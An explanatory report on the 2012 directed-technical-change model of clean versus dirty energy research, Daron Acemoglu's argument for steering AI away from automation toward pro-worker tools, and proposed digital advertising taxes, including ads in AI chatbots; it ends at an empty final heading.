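# Steering AI as clean energy was steered: Daron Acemoglu's argument from directed technical change

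## The 2012 model: how a temporary policy can redirect innovation

Directed technical change is the theory that prices, market sizes and policy determine which technologies improve, as well as how fast technology improves overall. Economists have applied it to wages, energy and climate policy. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) used it to show that, under certain conditions, a government can permanently move research from dirty to clean technology with temporary taxes and subsidies. Daron Acemoglu has since argued for steering artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way, away from automating people's work and towards tools that make workers more valuable. How far the energy case can support the AI case depends a good deal on the conditions in the 2012 model.

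Acemoglu is an Institute Professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and MIT's profile, *Daron Acemoglu*, lists the 2012 article among his notable publications. He shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity, not for his work on technology, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Daron Acemoglu*. His co-author Philippe Aghion shared the 2025 prize for the theory of growth through creative destruction, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). The 2012 model borrows its picture of innovation from that theory.

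John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, according to *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022), a review co-written by one of the 2012 model's developers. The growth models of the early 1990s nonetheless had a single kind of innovation, which could vary in speed but not direction. *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (Acemoglu, 1998) allowed the direction to vary. In that model, more skilled workers mean a bigger market for technologies that complement skill, so a wave of graduates first lowers the wage premium for skill and then, as those technologies arrive, raises it again, possibly above its original level. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) developed this into a general framework in which high prices draw innovation towards scarce inputs,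 while large markets draw it towards abundant ones.

At about the same time, Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, examined US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that energy-saving innovation increased with both energy prices and the quality of the existing knowledge inventors could build on. Both findings appear in the 2012 model as assumptions about how researchers behave.

### How scientists choose a sector

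The model economy makes one final good from a clean input and a dirty one, such as nonfossil and fossil energy. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the clean input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the dirty one, buyers raise their relative use of it by about ε%. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Acemoglu and colleagues expect ε to be high for energy, since renewable power would do the same job as fossil power if people could store and transport it efficiently.

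Workers produce each input with machines of differing quality. At the start of every period, a fixed number of scientists choose between clean and dirty research. Each then works on a randomly chosen machine in that sector and succeeds with probability η. A scientist who succeeds improves the machine by a fixed percentage and receives a one-period patent, which brings monopoly profits.

A 10% improvement adds more to a good machine than to a poor one, and the next researcher starts from the improved version. Research in a sector therefore builds on earlier research in the same sector, and in the basic model it gains nothing from research in the other sector.

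A scientist compares expected profits, clean to dirty:

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}=\frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\times\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\times\frac{L_c}{L_d}\times\frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

When the ratio is above 1, clean research is more profitable. The η term compares the chances of a breakthrough in the two sectors. The p term, the price effect, compares the prices of the two inputs. A machine is worth more if it makes something expensive, which favours the backward sector, because poor machines make expensive output. α is the share of machines in production, about a third. The L term, the market size effect, compares the number of workers in each sector, who are the potential users of a new machine. The last term, the productivity effect, compares the average quality, A, of the machines that scientists inherit from the previous period in each sector.

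The price effect and the productivity effect push research in opposite directions and cancel, apart from a small correction for research in the current period. The direction of research therefore depends mainly on market size. When the inputs are substitutes, workers move to the sector with the better machines, enlarging the market for its machines, so research follows whichever technology is already ahead.

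Suppose that clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones. That gap is illustrative, but the other values come from Acemoglu and colleagues: equal odds of success, α of one third, an elasticity of 3, and progress of 10% per five-year period in a sector that employs all the scientists. If all scientists work on dirty machines, the price effect multiplies the relative profit of clean research by 2.2, the market size effect by 0.35 and the productivity effect by 0.5, which gives a product of about 0.38. A scientist who switched to clean research could expect 38 cents for each dollar available in dirty research, so they would have reason not to switch.

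### Where the market leads

Nobody switches, so dirty machines improve by another 10% while clean ones do not improve. This makes the case for switching even weaker in the next period. Economists call this path dependence, the tendency of research to stay with the technology that is already ahead because new work builds on old. As an example, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that a better component for a fossil fuel power plant has a much larger market than a better component for a solar panel.

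Dirty production meanwhile grows without limit and damages the environment. The environment regenerates in proportion to its remaining quality, but past some level of production, the damage exceeds the regeneration. Once environmental quality reaches zero, it stays there. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an environmental disaster. They prove that it always happens without government intervention if clean and dirty inputs are substitutable and dirty technology starts with a large enough lead. Producers have no reason to stop because pollution is an externality, meaning the harm falls on people other than the producers.

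Even without policy, research can eventually shift to the clean sector if dirty production needs a resource that runs out, such as oil, because extraction costs rise as the resource is depleted. This shift is less dependable when private owners set the resource's price based on its future scarcity, since the price may then rise too slowly. It also does little to help with coal, which is a long way from running out.

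### Three cases

A subsidy can make clean research more profitable than dirty research, so scientists switch to it. While the subsidy lasts, clean machines improve and dirty ones do not. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, and scientists stay. The path dependence that had kept research in the dirty sector now keeps it in the clean one. This may still not avert disaster, because dirty production can keep growing after dirty research has stopped.

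If clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, meaning their elasticity of substitution is at least 1/(1−α) (1.5 when α is one third), dirty production stops growing. At an elasticity of 3, it eventually shrinks by about 9% every five years. A temporary subsidy is then enough to prevent disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition.

If clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, with an elasticity between 1 and 1.5, scientists still move to the clean sector for good, but dirty production keeps rising slowly. Better clean machines make the final good cheaper to produce, and the dirty sector uses that good to build its own machines, so clean progress also raises dirty output. At an elasticity of 1.2, dirty production would grow by about 1.9% per five-year period, which is enough to cause disaster eventually unless the government intervenes permanently.

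If the clean and dirty inputs are complements, with an elasticity below 1, the economy cannot grow without more of both. Research then favours the less advanced sector, so the market by itself directs scientists to clean technology until it catches up, and then they divide between the two sectors. A temporary subsidy does not change that long-run division. Dirty production grows with the rest of the economy, so only an end to growth averts disaster.

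Acemoglu and colleagues present the strong case as the realistic one for energy, but they did not estimate the elasticity. Later work gives them some support. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite economy-wide estimates between 2 and 3, and higher ones for electricity production, all above the threshold of 1.5.

### Why tax carbon and subsidise research as well?

A carbon tax, modeled as a tax on the dirty input, also makes clean research more attractive. In the example where clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, a tax of roughly 38% would redirect the scientists without a subsidy. But it would do so by making the economy's main input expensive while the clean alternative is still poor. A research subsidy changes the scientists' incentives directly, without taxing current production.

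The best policy in the model therefore uses a carbon tax to address the damage from present pollution and a subsidy to direct research. A further subsidy, on the use of machines, corrects for monopoly pricing and is unrelated to the environment. If clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes and the discount rate is low enough, both the carbon tax and the research subsidy eventually end.

A tax set at the true cost of pollution does not by itself give scientists the right incentive, because research has its own externality. An inventor improves every later machine that builds on the invention but earns nothing from those improvements. This would affect both sectors equally if they had the same future. But in an economy about to switch to clean energy, most of the value of a better gas turbine arrives soon, while most of the value of a better solar panel lies in later panels that build on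 it. Because inventors aren't rewarded for that later value, the market undervalues clean research more, as Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain. One-period patents exaggerate the problem, and longer patents reduce it without removing it.

The number of scientists in the model is fixed, so every clean researcher means one fewer dirty researcher, and output grows slowly while clean technology catches up. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous point out that this assumption matters. If subsidies could draw new people into research, the slowdown would presumably be smaller.

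### How large a subsidy, and for how long?

Acemoglu and colleagues give a formula for the smallest subsidy, as a share of profits, that guarantees a complete move to clean research. For elasticities of 2.5 or more (again with α at one third) it is

$$q>(1+\gamma\eta_d)^{-\varphi-1}\,\frac{\eta_d}{\eta_c}\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{\varphi}-1,\qquad \varphi=(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon)$$

where γη is the rate of progress per period, here 10%. An elasticity of 3 makes φ equal to −4/3. With clean machines half as productive as dirty ones, the subsidy must exceed 1.1^(1/3) × 0.5^(−4/3) − 1, which is 1.60, or about 160% of profits. This is the same 38 cents seen from the other end: multiply it by 2.6 and it comes to a dollar.

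The minimum subsidy falls as clean technology improves, from about 56% in the fifth period to 7% in the eighth. After the eighth period, clean machines are about 7% better than dirty ones. That is more than the lead of about 2.4% needed for clean research to be sure to continue without a subsidy, so the government can stop. The policy is temporary, but it lasts eight periods, or 40 years.

Growth is slower in the meantime. In the example, output takes three periods (15 years) of clean research to reach the level that one more period (five years) of dirty research would have brought.

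If the government waits ten years, dirty machines improve two more times, and the quality of clean machines falls from 50% to 41% of that of dirty ones. The opening subsidy must then exceed about 235%. It must also last ten periods, or 50 years, so the ten-year delay makes the policy end 20 years later.

### The calibration

In their simulations, Acemoglu and colleagues set the starting technologies to match world production of fossil and nonfossil energy between 2002 and 2006, and defined disaster as warming of 6°C. They tried elasticities of 3 and 10, and two discount rates, the rates at which people mark down future welfare relative to present welfare. Nicholas Stern had used 0.1% a year in his review of climate economics and William Nordhaus had used 1.5% in his climate model, a difference that explained much of their disagreement.

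The costs below are equivalent to a percentage cut in consumption in every period, compared with the best policy introduced at once.

| Elasticity | Discount rate | All research becomes clean | Cost of a ten-year delay | Cost of a carbon tax without the research subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | immediately | 8.50% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 1.5% | immediately | 0.69% | 1.66% |
| 3 | 0.1% | immediately | 2.30% | 1.92% |
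| 3 | 1.5% | around year 50 | 0.04% | 3.15% |

The 8.5% figure is the least typical because it requires both the low discount rate and the high elasticity. When inputs are near-perfect substitutes, anything learned about dirty technology during the delay is almost worthless after the switch, so waiting causes a large loss. Given the later estimates of 2 to 3, the rows for an elasticity of 3 probably deserve more weight. In those rows, the loss from a ten-year delay ranges from almost nothing to 2.3%.

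With an elasticity of 10 and the higher discount rate, a government that used only a carbon tax would initially have to set it 40 times higher than one that also subsidised research. But the tax in the combined policy is very low in this case, and the welfare loss from using only a carbon tax is 1.66%.

The elasticity also affects how quickly production follows research. With an elasticity of 10, the clean sector supplies 90% of inputs after 30 years. With an elasticity of 3 and the low discount rate, reaching that share takes more than a century, even though research switches immediately. With an elasticity of 3 and the high discount rate, the carbon tax rises for over 185 years, and the temperature rises for about 300, to a peak not far below the disaster level. All of these paths may understate warming, since Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that carbon leaves the atmosphere more slowly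 than their simple equation implies.

### When clean research does not replace dirty technology

In the model described so far, clean technology competes with dirty technology. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an economy with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting, for example by developing a chimney filter. Without policy, no scientists work on reducing pollution, and growth ends in disaster as before.

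Subsidies can still prevent that, but now they have to be permanent. A cleaner version of the old machine does not replace the original, so the market never takes over from the subsidies. The subsidies also slow long-run growth, because they keep taking scientists away from work that raises productivity. The best policy still includes a carbon tax, and it can omit the research subsidy only if patents last forever and later inventors do not build freely on earlier inventors' work. The result that temporary policy is enough therefore depends on the clean technology replacing the dirty one, and does not extend to every technology that reduces harm.

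The other variant lets knowledge cross between sectors, so that a discovery in dirty technology also helps clean research. This weakens path dependence because the backward sector can use the leader's knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues report that their main results still hold as long as a clean sector that is far ahead can keep advancing on its own knowledge. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous give a more exact condition for one simple form of spillover. If research in each sector draws equally on the knowledge of both, and α is one third, path dependence persists only when the elasticity is above 2.5. Below that, research settles into a steady split between clean and dirty, and the effect of a temporary push fades. The economy-wide estimates of 2 to 3 fall on both sides of this threshold, though equal reliance on both sectors' knowledge is an extreme assumption.

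In a 2016 follow-up, Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit, Douglas Hanley and William Kerr assumed a milder spillover, in which only radical innovations carry over from one technology to the other, and fitted the model to data on US energy firms. According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, the market in that version does move to clean research without intervention, helped by the rising price of an exhaustible fuel, but too late to avoid large climate damage. The best policy still combines both instruments, which Acemoglu described to the Stanford Social Innovation Review as high subsidies that phase out over time and carbon taxes that start low and then rise.

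## Acemoglu's case for steering AI away from automation

Acemoglu's argument about AI also concerns the direction of research. In his analogy, automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before, corresponds to dirty technology, and technology that creates new work for people corresponds to clean technology. The harm is to wages and jobs rather than the environment.

Acemoglu holds that prosperity spreads only if technology develops in ways that make workers more productive, and that institutions matter too, according to *Power and Progress* (2025), Markus' Academy's summary of his 2023 lecture on the book of that name, which he wrote with Simon Johnson. A common reply is that workers gain from better technology of any kind, because more productive firms want more workers and bid up wages to get them. Acemoglu and Johnson call this belief the productivity bandwagon.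 In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), Acemoglu describes it as a folk theorem of economics that is partly true but much too simple.

### How automation can lower wages

The theory behind this comes from Acemoglu's work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. New tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before a technology made it possible or useful, shift the balance back towards people. A simple identity helps to explain what happens to wages:

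$$\text{average pay}=\text{labour's share of output}\times\text{output per worker}$$

Automation raises output per worker, because firms use machines where they are cheaper than people. It also lowers labour's share of output, because people do fewer of the tasks. Average pay rises only if output per worker grows enough to outweigh the fall in labour's share. Automation that saves a firm very little money is therefore especially bad for workers, who lose tasks while output hardly grows.

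Labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Output per worker has to rise by about 61% to keep average pay unchanged after such a fall. In the US economy as a whole, labour's share fell from 58% to 52%, which requires a rise of about 12%. The three economists link these declines to automation, though the totals alone do not show how much of the fall automation caused.

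New tasks raise both output per worker and labour's share of income. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues consider new tasks the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share towards zero. The share rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century, and it is higher in rich, heavily automated countries than in poor ones.

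The recovery can take a long time and may not reach the people who lost out. British handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, and general wages recovered only later, as railways, new manufacturing industries and offices created better-paid work. In the United States between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including skilled factory and clerical jobs. After 1980, much of it was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require more education than the displaced workers had. More new tasks would therefore help only some workers unless the tasks also suited people without degrees.

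Pay also depends on how scarce a worker's expertise is. US air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within three days. So a technology can reduce pay without replacing anyone, by making a job easier to learn. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, which is probably one reason the earnings of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. The apps also opened the job to many people who evidently preferred it to their alternatives.

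### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This excludes many useful tools. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician do the same work faster, but the electrician may earn less if the price of the work falls far enough. A robot that installs cable makes part of the electrician's training worthless. Only technologies that create new tasks are pro-worker without qualification. Fibre-optic networks, for example, created installation and maintenance work that nobody had done before.

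They treat tools that let less expert workers do experts' existing tasks as ambiguous. For example, a pulse oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which previously took someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to test it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The medical technician gains, but the others may face more competition.

Teaching is the first of several examples in Acemoglu's lead essay for *Redesigning AI*, a 2021 forum in the magazine Boston Review. In the extract that MIT Sloan published as *The AI road not taken*, he contrasts two kinds of AI for schools. The first grades work automatically and replaces core teaching with online resources, while the second helps teachers adapt lessons to different students in real time. He expects the second to create new teaching tasks and increase demand for teachers.

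The 2026 paper describes such a tool in more detail. It would use short, regular quizzes and information from the classroom to identify what each student finds difficult, then suggest how to group the students and what to teach each group. The teacher could ignore the advice. Teachers would need new expertise to use the tool, and schools might want to hire more of them. This prediction about demand for teachers remains untested. The tool did not yet exist when Acemoglu and colleagues wrote the paper, but they were helping to develop it and planned to test it first in a large Indian state.

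Their examples of existing tools provide some evidence, though little of it concerns pay. An assistant at Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but no data are available on wages. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. These couriers had received worse customer reviews than their colleagues, but the chatbot closed that gap, and they went on to outperform the others.

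A policy that favours pro-worker AI, such as a subsidy, could end up supporting a tool that employers later use for surveillance. For example, an assistant for custodial workers in the Pacific Northwest suggests cleaning methods and uses computer vision to check the finished work. Amazon's Flex app manages delivery drivers and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use similar technology, and they do not know whether employers would eventually find the custodial assistant more profitable as a monitoring tool.

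### Why the market might automate too much

An innovator never captures the whole benefit of an invention, but Acemoglu argues in the MIT Sloan extract that this problem is worse for technologies that create new tasks. The inventor doesn't count the gains that go to workers as higher wages, or to later firms that find better ways to organise the new work and sell what it produces. A firm that automates a task, by contrast, saves on its own wage bill.

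Jobs also have value that employers have no reason to consider. When many people in a community lose their jobs, early deaths, family breakdown and substance abuse increase. A firm that automates does not pay for these effects, much as a power plant in the 2012 model does not pay for its pollution.

Acemoglu's AI argument also involves path dependence, but its causes differ from those in the 2012 model. He wrote in 2021 that AI researchers and companies herd on whichever approach is ahead, even if another would be more productive. The 2026 paper puts more weight on business models. Leading AI firms have built their expertise around selling automation software to other companies, and start-ups depend on those firms as platforms and customers. Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure how strong this effect is, whereas energy economists can estimate path dependence from patents.

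Researchers' norms also matter. At the Brookings panel *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Acemoglu said that much AI research stems from large businesses' wish to cut labour costs and from the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as an effort to make models humanlike. If researchers admire machines that match people at everything, they will tend to build replacements for workers even where tools that assist them would be worth more.

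US tax law also gives firms a financial reason to automate, because it taxes hiring people much more heavily than investing in equipment or software. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $22. With illustrative tax rates of 25% on labour and 5% on machines, the worker costs the firm $25 and the machine $23.10. The firm saves $1.90 an hour by automating, even though the machine uses $2 more in resources.

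A firm may also automate to avoid sharing its profits. Workers whose knowledge is essential to a successful product can often earn more than they would elsewhere. If such a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn $20 in another job, a machine that costs $25 an hour saves the firm $5. The worker loses $10, so the two together are $5 worse off. According to the 2026 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with this kind of extra pay.

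These are reasons why a market could automate too much, but whether it does is harder to establish. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotal evidence about where AI investment goes. They also consider that pro-worker tools may be less feasible or less profitable than they believe, but they doubt that this is the whole explanation.

In 2021, Acemoglu cited broader evidence, the slowdown in US productivity growth. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by almost 2% a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only a little over 0.5% a year in the three decades before he wrote. Over 30 years, the faster rate raises output by about 80% and the slower one by about 16%. The slowdown weakens the claim that the market was already choosing the best technologies, but it could have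 had causes unrelated to automation.

The case for assistants over replacements also depends on how reliable AI is. An automated system has to be right almost all the time, whereas an adviser can be useful despite mistakes because an expert checks its advice. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expected AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a substitute in most expert work, and they considered AGI distant. This part of their argument weakens as AI systems become able to do longer and harder work unsupervised.

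### What Acemoglu takes from energy

Acemoglu has used energy as an example of how innovation can go in the wrong direction and how to correct it. In Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI's Risks* (2021), he points out that oil and gas companies knew for decades that their products caused climate change, yet continued to receive subsidies and fought to keep clean energy marginal. He concludes that governments cannot leave the direction of innovation to the market.

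As a remedy, the 2021 essay calls for government involvement, a shift in norms and democratic oversight. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a new public narrative about fossil fuels, organised pressure and government policy together redirected innovation towards renewable energy, and they want the same combination for AI. The most direct parallel with clean energy is in MIT Better World's account of Acemoglu's views, which describes government support for research into AI that assists workers, provided through the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation and modelled on the subsidies that helped launch the renewable energy industry.

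The AI proposals include a clear counterpart to the 2012 model's research subsidy, but a weaker one to its carbon tax. Acemoglu and his co-authors want to tax labour and machines equally, which would remove automation's current tax advantage but would not charge firms for the social cost of lost jobs.

### From general aims to nine policies

The proposals have become more specific since 2021. MIT Better World lists research funding, tax reform, payment to people whose data AI companies now use for free, and a change of norms. The 2026 paper sets out nine policies:

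| Policy | How it would encourage pro-worker AI |
|---|---|
| Use public influence in health care and education | Public bodies buy, and pay for the use of, tools that support nurses and teachers, which gives developers a market |
| Build AI expertise in government | Knowledgeable staff set goals for those purchases and advise regulators |
| Direct research grants | Public money pays for work on how AI and people can make good decisions together |
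| Hold prize competitions | Developers compete on results, so officials need not choose a design in advance |
| Equalise taxes | Firms pay the same marginal tax on hiring and training as on equipment and software |
| Enforce antitrust law | Start-ups have more room to pursue business models other than automation and advertising |
| Strengthen workers' voice | Unions and other groups press for limits on surveillance and poorly tested AI |
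| Protect workers' expertise | Workers gain some control over the use of their work to train AI |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Nurses and others may legally do the more advanced work that AI tools make possible |

The government can steer AI most directly in health care and education, because it already pays for so much of both. Public insurance covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money pays for 92% of school spending. There is also a precedent in electronic health records. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to encourage their use, the share of US hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. Public money can evidently spread a technology quickly, but it is less certain that officials could identify in advance the tools that will make workers more valuable.

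Research grants would have to influence a field that has moved largely into companies. Industry hired close to 70% of new US AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Acemoglu and colleagues still think federal AI research funding at its 2022–2024 level of nearly $3 billion a year is enough to make a difference.

Looser licensing fits their definition of pro-worker technology less well than the other policies do. It would let nurse practitioners do some of the work of doctors, and paralegals do some of the work of lawyers. This would benefit the nurse practitioners and paralegals but create competition for the doctors and lawyers.

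The 2026 proposals put less emphasis on norms than the 2021 essay did. The three economists still blame part of the problem on the pursuit of AGI, but they write that, as economists, they have little to say about changing a field's ideology. The nine proposals don't include a tax on digital advertising, which Acemoglu and Johnson have proposed elsewhere.

None of these policies would ban automation. "Automation is not our enemy. Excessive automation is our enemy," Acemoglu said on a Social Science Space podcast. He wants to shift the balance of innovation so that it creates more new tasks to offset the ones machines take over. He was still making that case in July 2026 in an article for The Atlantic, which the MIT Stone Center summarises in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026).

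### Steering technology or sharing out income?

In the 2021 essay, Acemoglu rejects the alternative of letting firms automate freely and then redistributing the gains through taxes and benefits. He supports a stronger safety net but calls it a "fantasy" to build shared prosperity mainly on redistribution. He argues that prosperity in the Nordic countries spread mostly through good jobs. Unions and employers agreed on wages for whole industries, so a firm that became more productive kept the extra profit, which gave it a strong incentive to innovate and invest.

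His other reason is political. He argues that without meaningful work, most people would lack a viable social purpose and democracy could hardly function. A failing democracy might never enact generous redistribution, and if it did, it could not guarantee that the redistribution would last.

Daniel Susskind, an economist who studies the future of work, objected in one of the ten responses in Boston Review's forum. He points out that redistribution would have to be the main source of prosperity only if most people had no work, which Acemoglu does not expect. If 15% or 20% of people were out of work, redistribution might well be enough.

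Susskind then uses Acemoglu's climate analogy to criticize his plan. Governments respond to climate change both by cutting emissions (mitigation) and by preparing for higher temperatures (adaptation). Acemoglu's plan for AI includes only mitigation, although he admits that redirecting the technology would be difficult. Susskind asks what happens to workers if the attempt fails.

Susskind's answer depends on how closely work is tied to purpose. If people need jobs to have purpose, the state may have to guarantee them, and he notes that seven of the world's ten largest employers are already state institutions. If they don't, governments can support people's incomes and help them find purpose elsewhere. He doubts that the tie is as close as Acemoglu assumes, since about two-thirds of US workers report that they are not engaged in their jobs, and about 15 million people in the United Kingdom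 volunteer.

Acemoglu closed the forum with a reply titled *AI Can Still Be Redirected*. Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* summarises it as an argument that it is not too late to use technology to create jobs and support freedom and democracy. At the 2024 Brookings panel, Acemoglu and Susskind still differed in emphasis. Acemoglu said AI's effect on work depends on what society chooses to do with it. Susskind expected there to be jobs in the near term, but thought many people would lack the right skills, live in the wrong place or be unwilling to take them. Later in the century, he said, there might not be enough demand for human work, and the problem would be how to share out income.

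The two positions are compatible, since a government could fund pro-worker AI and prepare in case that fails. The 2026 paper recommends preparing for many possible futures, including some with AGI, but none of its nine policies would provide an income for people whose work AI had made worthless.

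## The digital advertising tax: Romer's version and Acemoglu and Johnson's

Acemoglu and Johnson also want to tax digital advertising, an idea they adapted from Paul Romer, who received a Nobel prize in economics in 2018. All three want the tax to change how companies earn money, so they would be pleased if it eventually raised very little.

### Romer's progressive tax

Romer argued in *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech* (2019) that Facebook and Google profit from a business model that spreads misinformation and erodes trust in democracy. They sell ads targeted using what they know about each user, so they earn more the longer people stay. In *Why We Should Tax Digital Advertising* (2021), an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, he said Facebook had discovered that angry exchanges were the best way to keep people online. He proposed a tax on revenue from targeted ads, which a company could avoid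 by charging for subscriptions instead.

Romer would tax revenue rather than profit because profit is easy to move. Suppose a platform earns $10 billion from ads shown to Americans, then pays $9 billion to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country for the use of software. Its US profit is now at most $1 billion, but its US advertising revenue is still $10 billion, because that revenue depends on where the viewers are. A state could use the same rule to work out its share. In *FAQs on Targeted Digital Ad Tax*, Romer gives the example of a company that earns $100 million from ads in the United States and has 7% of its viewers in New York. New York could tax $7 million of that revenue.

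In 2019 Romer suggested a rate of zero on the first $1 billion of annual revenue, rising with each further billion. He raised the threshold to $5 billion in a May 2021 essay, *Taxing Digital Advertising*. Above that threshold, the rate starts at 5% and climbs to more than 70% on revenue above $60 billion. Each rate applies only to the revenue within its bracket, so Microsoft, with a projected $6.7 billion of US digital advertising revenue in 2021, would have owed 5% of $1.7 billion, or about $85 million.

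The steep rates give large companies a reason to break up. A company with $60 billion of advertising revenue would owe about $22 billion a year, whereas two companies with $30 billion each would owe about $10 billion between them, so splitting in two would save $12 billion. Switching to subscriptions would save the full $22 billion. Romer also tried a schedule with a lower top rate, 50%, that raised the same $22 billion from the single company. He preferred the higher top rate because a split saved only $7.5 billion under the 50% schedule.

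### Acemoglu and Johnson's flat tax

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson recommend a flat 50% tax that starts once a company's annual digital advertising revenue passes $500 million. It would apply first to revenue in the United States. They describe Romer as more concerned with market power and the size of the largest platforms, while their own aim is to discourage digital advertising itself. They argue that if Meta split into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, three companies with the same business model would do much the same harm. The two proposals differ partly in emphasis, since Romer also wants companies to move to subscriptions.

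Acemoglu and Johnson don't make clear whether the 50% tax applies to all of a company's advertising revenue or only the part above $500 million. They call for a high rate "above some low threshold of revenues", which suggests only the excess. *The case for taxing digital advertising*, Walsh's summary for MIT Sloan, describes a 50% tax "for companies" whose revenue passes the threshold, which could mean all of it. Taxing only the excess fits their aims better. If the tax covered all revenue, a company that grew from $500 million to $501 million would owe about $250 million, and Acemoglu and Johnson say they chose the threshold partly to protect new entrants.

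| US digital advertising revenue | Romer (2021) | Acemoglu and Johnson, on the part above $500 million | Acemoglu and Johnson, on all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.25 billion | $4.75 billion | $5 billion |
| $60 billion | about $22 billion | $29.75 billion | $30 billion |
| $100 billion | a little over $50 billion | $49.75 billion | $50 billion |

The two taxes are almost the same for a $100 billion company, but a $10 billion company would owe 19 times as much under Acemoglu and Johnson's as under Romer's. Their tax also gives companies hardly any reason to split. A $60 billion company that divided in two would save only $250 million, from a second exemption, compared with $12 billion under Romer's schedule.

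### How the tax is supposed to affect AI

Acemoglu and Johnson connect the tax with AI for two reasons. Platforms earn more from advertising when they hold people's attention, and emotionally charged material holds it well. Generative AI makes such material easier to produce and to tailor to each person, so Acemoglu and Johnson expect both the profits and the harm to grow.

Their other argument is that companies that depend on collecting data direct too much research towards surveillance, addiction and automation, and that a few of them are powerful enough to suppress alternatives. A tax that pushed these companies towards other business models might broaden innovation and leave more room for AI that complements workers. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* (2025) notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $75 billion on its AI build-out in 2025 and earned nearly 75%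 of its revenue from advertising. But that budget also covered cloud computing and data centres, so it doesn't show how much AI research serves advertising.

AI chatbots have begun to carry ads since Acemoglu and Johnson wrote. OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT in February 2026, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put their revenue at $1 billion a year by the end of August. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the service, which covered 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that a language model helps choose an ad by interpreting the user's intent over several turns of conversation. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations.

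Google also places ads in its AI search answers. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) discusses these alongside the ads in ChatGPT. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), Microsoft has designed ad formats for its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its apps.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The August figure was well below the pace needed to meet the 2026 forecast. If OpenAI earned the full $2.5 billion in the United States, it would owe $1 billion under Acemoglu and Johnson's tax and nothing under Romer's. Romer's tax would give a new advertising business little reason to change its business model until it was already large.

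Acemoglu and Johnson compare their tax to cigarette taxes. Comparing it with the 2012 model is this report's inference, but the mechanism is similar. In that model, taxing the profits from dirty research moves scientists towards clean research, just as subsidising clean research does. If clean research earns 38 cents for each dollar that dirty research earns, a tax of about 62% on dirty profits has the same effect as the 160% subsidy.

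The advertising tax, however, targets a business model and affects automation only indirectly. A company can avoid the tax by selling subscriptions instead of ads, including subscriptions to software that replaces employers' staff. OpenAI already sells both ads and business services, so a tax on ads would make the business services relatively more attractive. The tax might therefore reduce manipulation without producing more tools for workers, unless other policies made those tools profitable.

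### Would users be better off?

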